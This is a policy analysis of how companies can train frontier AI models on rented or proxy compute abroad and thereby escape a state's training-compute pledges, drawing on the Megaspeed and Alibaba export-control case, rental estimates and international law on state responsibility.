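# Covering rented, offshore and proxy compute in a state's AI commitments

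## What does a pledge on frontier training cover, and how does foreign compute escape it?

Frontier training means training an AI model with about as much computation as the most capable models of the day use. Developers do this over weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips wired together in a data center. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these totals, puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the compute (computing power) used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

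Lawmakers and treaty drafters use this total mostly because they lack a better measure. They are concerned about dangerous capability, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that people understand the dangers of AI systems too poorly to ban dangerous development as such, so large training runs serve as a stand-in. The thresholds vary widely. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that the EU AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while the US AI Diffusion Framework, which never took effect, used 10^26. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring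 for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

### What a state might promise

The simplest pledge is a ceiling, which bars any training run that uses more than a stated amount of compute. A prior-notice pledge allows a run once the state has told its partners about it. A reporting pledge requires the state to give its partners information at intervals during the run or after it ends. A state can also pledge to allow large runs only if the developer meets safety conditions, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding its files against theft.

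To report on training runs, a state can collect its companies' records at the end of the year, but to give prior notice, it must learn of a planned run before training starts. That is hard even when a company trains in its home country, and harder when the chips are in another country under someone else's name.

A state may also make such a promise in exchange for benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest drawing reluctant countries into their treaty with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A joint AI project, in which several states pool chips and researchers, could set similar terms for an entrant, a state that accepts commitments as a condition of joining. If the entrant's companies can continue an undeclared training run on machines in a country outside the project, the entrant can use its partners' chips and still keep its own program. The partners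 would then be sharing their chips in return for a promise that covers only part of the entrant's AI work.

Observers disagree about how informative a FLOP total still is. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and that the question is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities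 require.

Nesov's point is fair, but for foreign compute the direction matters more than the exact figure. The fewer FLOP a frontier model needs, the smaller the cluster required to train it, and the more companies and countries can supply one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposed agreements, concludes that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail.

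Developers now follow a model's main training with a stage that teaches it to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* argues that each FLOP used in this stage adds far more capability than another FLOP of main training, so a single total of training compute understates the model's capability. A company could therefore do most of its training at home, within the rules, and move a comparatively small but valuable part abroad.

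### How a company gets hold of compute

The most visible way for a company to get compute abroad is to build a data center there and fill it with its own chips. It can instead use co-location, which means putting its chips in someone else's building and paying for space, power and cooling.

The company can also rent compute instead of owning it. It can rent a dedicated cluster, which the provider sets aside for one customer for months or years, or rent by the hour from a shared pool and stop at any time. Both are forms of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing, storage and networking and runs its own software. It can also buy from a reseller, who rents capacity from a larger provider and sells it on in pieces. The larger provider may then know only the reseller, not the reseller's customers. An ordinary reseller doesn't deliberately hide its customers,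 while a proxy obtains or uses compute on behalf of someone who wants to stay hidden, but the two can look much alike to the provider.

Large developers commonly rent compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns because some of the largest developers run mainly on rented machines. An inspector who counted only the chips that a state's companies own could miss most of their training, even if every data center were visible.

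Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. A company from almost any of them that needs a large cluster therefore has an obvious reason to look abroad, whether or not it is trying to hide anything.

### State A and its company Alder

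Suppose State A has promised its treaty partners that no training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP without prior notice. Alder, a company headquartered in State A, rents three clusters in three other countries for 100 days each. Each cluster has 12,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. At ordinary efficiency, each cluster delivers roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is below the ceiling, but together they deliver about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

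If Alder uses all of that compute to train one model, State A has broken its promise. Alder doesn't need to run the clusters at the same time. It can train for 100 days in one country, then copy the half-finished model to the next and continue. State A may know nothing about it, and its partners' inspectors could visit every data center in State A without finding a violation.

The size of the order is realistic. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100. Tan also lists ways a foreign customer could obscure its total compute use, including splitting a workload across several data centers.

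A lower ceiling would make evasion harder for Alder but not impossible. At Anthropic's recommended 10^25 FLOP, each of the three clusters would exceed the ceiling on its own, and Alder would have to split the same run into at least thirteen pieces. But the state would then have to watch rentals of a few thousand chips, and there are many more of those than of larger rentals.

### Four states around one cluster

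Each of Alder's clusters can involve up to four states. The home state is the one whose company uses the compute and whose pledge is at issue, and the host state is where the data center stands. The cloud provider and the chip supplier may each come from another state. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, draws three of these distinctions. It asks how much AI compute stands on a country's territory, and what nationality the data centers' owners and the chip vendors have. A pledge also involves the nationality of the customer.

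| State | In the example | What it can usually see | What it can usually command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | State A | Alder's accounts, foreign payments and plans, if it asks for them | Alder's own conduct, through licenses, fines and orders to disclose |
| Host state | Each of the three countries with a cluster | The building, its power supply, chips that pass through customs | Entry, inspection and shutdown of the site |
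| Provider's state | The country where the cloud company has its headquarters | Through the provider: who signed the contract, how many chips, for how long | The provider's records and services, often across borders |
| Chip supplier's state | The United States, for Nvidia chips | Sales, export licenses, declared destinations | Conditions on sale and resale, and future supply |

The host state has the most direct control over the machines. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, describes compute governance, or governing AI through the chips it runs on, as a model that gives a special role to states with compute on their territory. But a host sees only one cluster, which in Alder's case is below the ceiling, and the host has no ceiling to enforce unless it has joined the treaty.

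The provider's state can often obtain data held outside its borders. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* points to two laws that apply to providers' operations abroad. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to hand over data in their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. But providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, Tan notes, although they have the technical means to do so. An order for records might therefore produce Alder's name, a chip count and a bill, without showing whether the chips trained a model or answered customers' questions.

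The chip supplier's state acts mainly when the chips are sold. Tan explains that the United States can restrict what a foreign data center rents out by writing conditions into the export license for the center's chips. Once the chips are in place, the supplier's state depends on the buyer's honesty or on some way of checking compliance.

One state can fill several of these roles, as the United States often does. There can also be more states involved. If Alder's three clusters belong to three providers from three further countries, eight states have some connection with the run, and seven of them see at most part of it or a shipment of chips. If a single provider owned all three clusters, it could add up the compute used on them, provided it had a reason to. Otherwise only Alder knows the total, and State A is the government best placed to demand it.

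### Place, person or product

A state can define its pledge by territory, so that the pledge covers every training run within its borders, whoever the customer is. Inspectors can work with this definition because they know which sites to visit, but it misses all three of Alder's clusters, which are abroad.

The pledge can be defined by person, so that it covers the state's companies and nationals wherever they compute. This would cover Alder, but not a foreign proxy that trains the model in its own name and passes it on. A test of who owns or controls the customer narrows that gap. The American remote access rule of November 2026 includes such a test, based on where the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

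A state can instead define the pledge by product, so that it covers any model released or used in the country, wherever it was trained. The EU AI Act largely works this way, since its duties apply to models on the EU market. This definition misses models that their developers keep secret or use only abroad.

A pledge by product also fits best with attempts to replace FLOP with a measure of the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Such a limit would be the same for a model trained on three rented clusters as for one trained at a single site at home. But somebody would still have to get access to the model to measure it, and Alder can keep its model on a server anywhere.

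Definition by place would very nearly be enough if every country joined. Scher and colleagues want worldwide participation, and would allow no concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Each of Alder's clusters would then have inspectors in it, and the only remaining task would be to add up their findings. This may be why the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include little on rental. Two would have compute providers check their customers, and one would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement. A single state's pledge, or a treaty among a few, doesn't have universal membership, so its definition has to include persons, products or both, and the drafters would need to decide how to combine them.

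### Why the evidence comes from export controls

No government has much experience checking a foreign training pledge. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which is much less than a limit on training checked by inspectors. But the United States has spent years trying to keep advanced chips from China, and watching Chinese companies use such chips in other countries instead. Nearly everything known about using foreign compute to get around a rule comes from that experience.

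Export controls and pledges have different aims. An export control denies a rival something. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, said the remote access rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A pledge is a state's promise about itself, and covering foreign compute is meant to make that promise complete. State A's pledge allows Alder's rentals as long as State A counts them and gives notice when the total requires it. If Alder were Chinese, an American export official would want to stop the rental.

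Washington has to learn about a Chinese customer from the outside, through providers, chip sellers and intelligence, whereas State A can order Alder to hand over its records. A home state that intends to keep its pledge therefore has an easier task than an export-control agency. If State A is indifferent, or is itself behind the run, its treaty partners must also rely on outside sources, and most of them lack Washington's leverage over the supply of chips.

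A difference in motive also limits what the American record can prove. When Tan wrote in May 2026, Chinese companies' rentals of advanced chips abroad were "perfectly legal" under US law, so the companies had little reason to hide them. Their contracts are good evidence of how easily a company can rent a large cluster in another country, but much weaker evidence of how well it could conceal one.

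## How do companies train models on computers in other countries?

Alder, the company from State A, could train a model abroad without sending employees there. It would have to sign a contract, move its data, run the job remotely and transfer the finished model back. Each stage leaves records with different people, and State A can obtain only some of those records.

### From contract to finished model

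The contract fixes the type and number of chips, the length of the rental and the price. It is often signed before the cluster is built. Many rented clusters belong to neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. A neocloud usually waits for a guaranteed customer before it buys the chips, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, and the customer's deposit helps make the order possible. Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

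Records of the deal can exist months before training starts. The provider has the contract, and banks in both countries have records of the payment. If the provider pledges its equipment as security for the deposit, a company registry may have a copy of that agreement. When the chips arrive, the host state's customs service records the shipment under the provider's name, not Alder's. This stage is the most useful for a state that has promised prior notice, because State A can reach Alder's payment records and copy of the contract under its own law before the run begins.

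Alder then has to get its training data to the cluster. A language model reads text as word fragments called tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens take up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in about half a day. Images and video take up far more. The network carrier can measure the traffic but can't read it if Alder encrypts it. Alder can also have someone carry the data on hard drives by plane, which leaves few records beyond a ticket and perhaps a customs declaration.

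Once the data is there, Alder's engineers log in, install their own software and start the run from their desks at home. They watch it for weeks, restart it when chips fail and save copies of the half-finished model. How much the provider learns depends on the service. If Alder rents bare machines, the provider knows how many chips it has supplied, how much power they draw and which ones have broken. If Alder uses a managed platform, where the provider's own software runs the training, the provider can record much more about the job. The full training log stays with Alder in either case. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) objects that the Senate's version of this US bill on cloud rentals covers only raw infrastructure, so a company could train the same model on a managed platform instead.

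The last stage is the return of the weights, the numbers set during training that make up the finished model. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive or passes through the same 10-gigabit line in half an hour. Nobody along the way has much reason to notice it. Alder may instead leave the weights abroad and serve its users from the foreign data center, or publish the model for anyone to download.

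Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, described the same sequence to Asia Times. Chinese companies can't import the chips, he said, but "you can export your data to train your model" and then import the result.

### What Chinese companies have rented

Most of the known cases come from newspaper reports, often with unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported one of the smallest in June 2025. It said that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data center to process it. According to Asia Times, the Journal found no apparent breach of the law. In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was getting access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The chips were from the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100.

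The largest Chinese technology companies do this too. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their models in Southeast Asian data centers. Insiders described a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when the US government tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The companies leased from non-Chinese operators, and a data-center executive in Singapore called the arrangement "an obvious choice", according to TechSpot.

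Tencent's $1.2 billion agreement with a Japanese provider dates from December 2025. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a local cloud operator. TechRepublic put the value of the ByteDance deal at $2.5 billion in *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. It is one of the better-documented deals because Nvidia publicly called it legal, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

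A treaty partner can't tell from chip counts alone whether a cluster matters. The table estimates how long each cluster would need to reach a given amount of training if it trained a single model the whole time, at the same efficiency as Alder's clusters. The estimates assume that each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100-class chips, and count a Blackwell chip as a little more than two H100s.

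| Customer and place | Reported | Chips | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four engineers' company, Malaysia | June 2025 | about 2,400 | 120 | 1,200 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | November 2025 | about 2,300 Blackwell | 56 | 560 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | December 2025 | 15,000 B200 | 9 | 86 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | March 2026 | 36,000 B200 | 4 | 36 |

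If China had made State A's promise, ByteDance could break it in five weeks at one site, without splitting the run. The two small clusters would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but if the ceiling were 10^25, each could exceed it within about four months. Chip counts and prices can't show whether any of these companies did anything like this.

There is much less public evidence about Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the newest American models in benchmark tests. A senior White House official then accused the company of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that the official had not coordinated this statement with the Commerce Department, which enforces the export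 controls.

A few days later the department's enforcement staff began listing the countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China and, separately, the countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. The United States had been restricting China's access to such chips since 2022, but it was August 2026 before its enforcement staff set out to map where Chinese companies were renting them. Most treaty partners would start with less information than the United States had.

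### Which of these deals were lawful

Until November 2026, American law let a Chinese company rent Nvidia's best chips from their owner in Malaysia or Japan without a license. A seller needed a license, however, to supply those chips to the company's own Malaysian subsidiary. That requirement has applied since November 2023 to companies headquartered in China and to their subsidiaries in any country, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026).

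On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that closed a potential loophole it had created a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Companies may have used the loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. The bureau says the guidance only clarified what the law already required, but some sellers may have read the rules differently. Purchases from that year are therefore harder to classify than rentals.

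Taking restricted chips into China without a license has remained illegal. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that under the Trump administration it has charged seventeen people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

On this reading, all four deals in the table were lawful when the companies made them, as long as the chips' owners were not under Chinese control. The remote access rule has since changed this. Data centers that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

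None of these distinctions matters directly for State A's pledge, because a lawfully rented chip counts toward the ceiling just as much as a smuggled one. But the American experience suggests how companies will respond to a badly drafted pledge. Companies rented chips when buying them required a license and renting them did not. If State A's pledge covered only the chips its companies own, Alder would have the same incentive to rent.

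### Megaspeed

The customers in the cases above dealt fairly directly with a provider, but several companies can stand between the customer and the chips, as with Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. It began as a spinoff of the Chinese games company 7Road, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and became a major buyer of Nvidia chips. Its 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang's *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

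Its best-documented customer is Alibaba, which dealt with it through a Singapore subsidiary called Apex Enterprise Solutions. Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, traced Apex through company records. Apex dates from July 2023, is registered at a building Alibaba leases, and belongs to Alibaba Group through a Cayman Islands company.

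In January 2024 Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed. On 18 June it paid up to $474 million in advance, while Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged computer equipment and other rights to Apex as security. Stanciuc, citing customs data that Bloomberg analyzed, writes that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the deal was for renting AI computing power and that the payment served as a deposit. If so, Alibaba funded much of the hardware it then rented, although Megaspeed owned it.

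The deals grew much larger. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) cites two estimates. Bloomberg calculated from Malaysian and Indonesian trade records that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. A source familiar with the deals told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia. The two sums can't be added because Apex's deposits may have paid for some of the equipment Megaspeed bought.

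On 1 December 2026 Reuters published an even larger figure, $13.3 billion, from Megaspeed's internal records. The records cover 110 contracts that the company approved in 2024 and 2025, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). One of Megaspeed's suppliers had links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that the total spans contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so the same money may well appear in it more than once. About $300 million of it comes from cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own units in Singapore and Malaysia. Apex's agreements in the records include Blackwell systems and capacity through 2028.

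Some of the chips were in Johor, in southern Malaysia. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, in a data center of the Malaysian company YTL. An inspector who asked for the tenant's name would have been told "Speedmatrix". To trace the chips to Alibaba, the inspector would have had to go through Speedmatrix's parent in Singapore, that parent's customer Apex, and Apex's owner in the Cayman Islands.

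Reporters pieced together much of this chain from company registries, a security agreement and customs data, all of which a government could also have consulted. They could not learn from these records how much compute Alibaba used or what it trained. Finding that out would require Megaspeed's service records or Alibaba's own.

### The seven listed firms

The Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. According to the Department of Justice, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The department says that American agents and Singaporean police also inspected the company on site that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

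On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List. Anyone sending American technology to a listed company needs a license, and the department will deny applications for these seven by default.

| Firm | Country | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The cloud company at the center of the case |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's current owner |
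| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary, reported to have run chips for Alibaba |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Related to Megaspeed |
| PT Megaspeed International | Indonesia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

After two years of investigation, the department apparently listed one of the seven firms, PT Megaspeed International, under the wrong country. The American rule places it in Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry said the company was neither a Malaysian entity nor a tenant in any Malaysian data center, and Tan Ai Leng identifies it as Indonesian.

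The Megaspeed case involves two activities. The first is renting computing power to Alibaba from data centers in Southeast Asia, which was not in itself illegal at the time. The public evidence for this is good, and a person close to Alibaba has confirmed the purpose of the deal. The second is moving chips into China, which would have been a crime. US officials suspect Megaspeed of this but have not publicly shown that it happened. The department says it listed the seven firms because of a "significant risk" that they are or could become involved in diversion, but the rule does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. No criminal charges against Megaspeed were publicly known by late November.

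Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to fight the decision by all legal means.

American investigators have also looked into who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Nvidia's sales to it would have required licenses even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia.

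The listing restricts what the seven firms can receive from now on, but they keep the chips they already have. Radar Digital notes that the listing by itself doesn't ban them from renting out computing power. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, questioned whether it would even stop them from getting new chips, because it lacked the footnote that often extended earlier listings of this kind to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS rejected that reading and said existing rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

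The US government had to trace the chips to the customer, but a state checking its own pledge could order its equivalent of Alibaba to list every affiliate that buys compute, every deposit and every cluster. It could then check the list against registries and customs data like those the reporters used.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent from cloud providers, because the providers don't publish it. Researchers have to estimate it from chip sales and news reports. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would have the same total computing power.

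King calculates the upper figure by subtraction, starting with the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. The leading American AI developers use about 5 million of those, which leaves 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King estimates that 9 million are available to rent. This is the whole rental market, so Chinese companies could reach the figure only if nobody else rented any.

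The lower figure, 670,000, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to that, if those reports are accurate. Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million, using a simulation that drew many possible values for each uncertain quantity.

IAPS's best-known claim is that rented compute could add at least 60 percent to China's total in 2026. It bases this on King's lower figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents, which is 60 percent only if China has about 1.1 million without the rentals. Other estimates of China's own stock are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that they made up roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, to which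 the same rentals would add about a third.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides a rough check on these figures. It estimates that Chinese AI companies need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train their models and serve their users. If China owns 2 million, some 800,000 would have to come from elsewhere, which is close to both King's lower figure and the simulation's result. This agreement is only weak support, because Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone spans more than 800,000.

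The figure of 670,000 is uncertain for other reasons too. Some reported deals are for capacity that the provider has yet to install, and King writes of Malaysia that China "is renting, or will be renting" there. Small or discreet rentals never reach the press, which would make the figure too low. A companion piece in ChinaTalk concludes that the US government cannot know how China uses such compute without information from the cloud providers, and recommends rules requiring them to identify their customers.

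Even at the lower figure, if all 670,000 H100-equivalents trained models for 100 days at the efficiency assumed for Alder, they could deliver about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough for more than twenty runs at State A's ceiling, or four the size of Grok 4. The real number of such runs would be much lower, because the chips are spread over many sites and spend much of their time serving users. But a verification scheme that left out rented compute would miss about as much compute as Epoch's central estimate for smuggling.

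### American developers also rent

Chinese companies rent compute abroad partly because they can't buy the best chips, but renting is also normal for the leading American developers. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. These cloud companies own virtually all the compute the two developers use.

Most of the rented compute is probably in the United States, where most of the world's new AI compute goes, but the providers are expanding abroad. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share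 of the cooling and networking, so one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. If completed, the site would have about as much capacity as King's lower estimate for everything that Chinese companies rent.

An American pledge limited to American soil would therefore miss a frontier-size cluster that nobody had tried to hide. The US government could close that gap more easily than most governments. The developer, the cloud provider and the chip designer are usually all American, so it could demand the contract, the service records and the sales records under its own law, whereas State A could make such demands only of Alder.

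## When must a state answer for what its companies compute abroad?

State A's promise to give notice of any run above 10^26 FLOP doesn't specify whose runs it covers, or what State A owes its partners if Alder exceeds that ceiling on rented clusters abroad and tells nobody. On a strict reading, State A is in breach as soon as the run passes the ceiling. On a more lenient reading, it only had to make a serious effort to stop Alder. If the promise covers only the government's own conduct, State A may owe nothing. Where a treaty doesn't settle the question, general international law mostly favors the lenient answers.

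### Making law for Alder and enforcing it

A state can make law for many more people and events than it can police. The classic authority is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), let Turkey try a French officer over a collision on the high seas. The court held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states much freer to apply their own laws, in their own courts, to events elsewhere.

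State A could therefore make it a crime for Alder to start a large run in a host country without giving notice. But it could not send officers to search the data center unless the host agreed. Otherwise, it would have to enforce the law at home by fining the company, freezing its accounts, demanding its contracts and training logs, or questioning its engineers.

A state normally needs a recognized link to conduct abroad before it can apply its law to that conduct. The least controversial link is territory. State A can treat much of Alder's run as conduct on its own soil because Alder's engineers work there, but it loses that argument if Alder moves the team abroad.

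Nationality is the next most accepted link. A state may regulate its citizens and its companies, including Alder, wherever they are.

States disagree more about jurisdiction based on effects. Since 1945, American courts have applied antitrust law to foreign cartels that harm the American market. State A could use the same reasoning against a foreign company that sells its model to State A's users. If a developer keeps its model secret, State A would struggle to show any effect at home.

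A state may also protect itself against a few serious acts by foreigners abroad, such as counterfeiting its currency or spying on it. One of State A's treaty partners might argue that an undeclared frontier run is a threat of this kind. Other states would probably resist, because a government could say the same of almost any advanced industry.

Laws that apply abroad have become common. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) attributes this partly to people moving across borders and to the growing number of multinational companies. But these links only permit a state to legislate. The UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights note that human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate their companies' activities abroad. If State A's partners want it to regulate Alder's foreign runs, the treaty must require it.

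### When a private run counts as the state's own

State A would be directly responsible if Alder's run counted as the state's own act. The rules are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a statement of existing law. A state answers for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, but not normally for private companies.

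Article 5 makes an exception for companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. The commission's commentary gives the example of private security firms that guard prisons. If State A's law put Alder in charge of screening travelers at the border, Alder's decisions about travelers would count as State A's acts, but its training of a commercial model would not, even if the same engineers worked on both.

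Under Article 8, private conduct also counts as the state's own if the company acts on "the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. It is hard to say how much control that takes. The ICJ set a demanding standard in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and had helped choose their targets. The court held it responsible for its own part in the conflict but not for the rebels' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. Eatwell's *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* describes this as the test for identifying a state's agents.

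In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test for organized armed groups, which required only that a state have "overall control" of the group. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility and kept its own stricter one.

Owning a company isn't enough either. According to the commission's commentary, international law treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the state uses its ownership to direct the particular conduct. Even if State A held 60% of Alder's shares, paid half the rent on its clusters and welcomed the results, the run would probably still be attributed to Alder alone. If a minister ordered Alder to train that model and keep it quiet, the run would be attributed to State A. But the proof would be in State A's own files, which its partners are unlikely to see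 without a leak. Quiet encouragement is easier to arrange than a written order, and under this test it wouldn't make State A responsible for the run.

A state can also become responsible for private conduct afterward, under Article 11, by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. The ICJ found that the 1979 student occupation of the American embassy in Tehran became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. State A could become responsible for Alder's unfinished run in the same way, by publicly defending it as a national project and refusing to stop it. Merely buying access to the finished model would hardly be enough.

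### A duty to prevent

State A's partners would have an easier case if the treaty obliged State A to prevent such runs. In the Bosnian case, for example, the ICJ found that the massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's own act, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia had the necessary control over the perpetrators. But the court held that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over them, knew of the danger and did nothing.

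Due diligence, the legal standard for such duties, measures a state's effort against what it knew and could have done. Under general international law, the duty mostly concerns harm that starts on a state's own territory or in places it controls, so it would do little about clusters in other countries. Training a large model also isn't in itself a recognized harm. State A's partners would therefore need to write the duty into the treaty.

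Deep-sea mining is a fairly close model. A company may mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor must ensure that the company follows the rules even though the mining takes place far outside its territory. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the UN's maritime tribunal, advised that this is a duty of effort. The sponsor must adopt suitable laws and supervise the company, but if it has done so, it is not liable when the company breaks the rules. The chamber also refused to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, because it feared that companies would then register in "sponsoring States of convenience".

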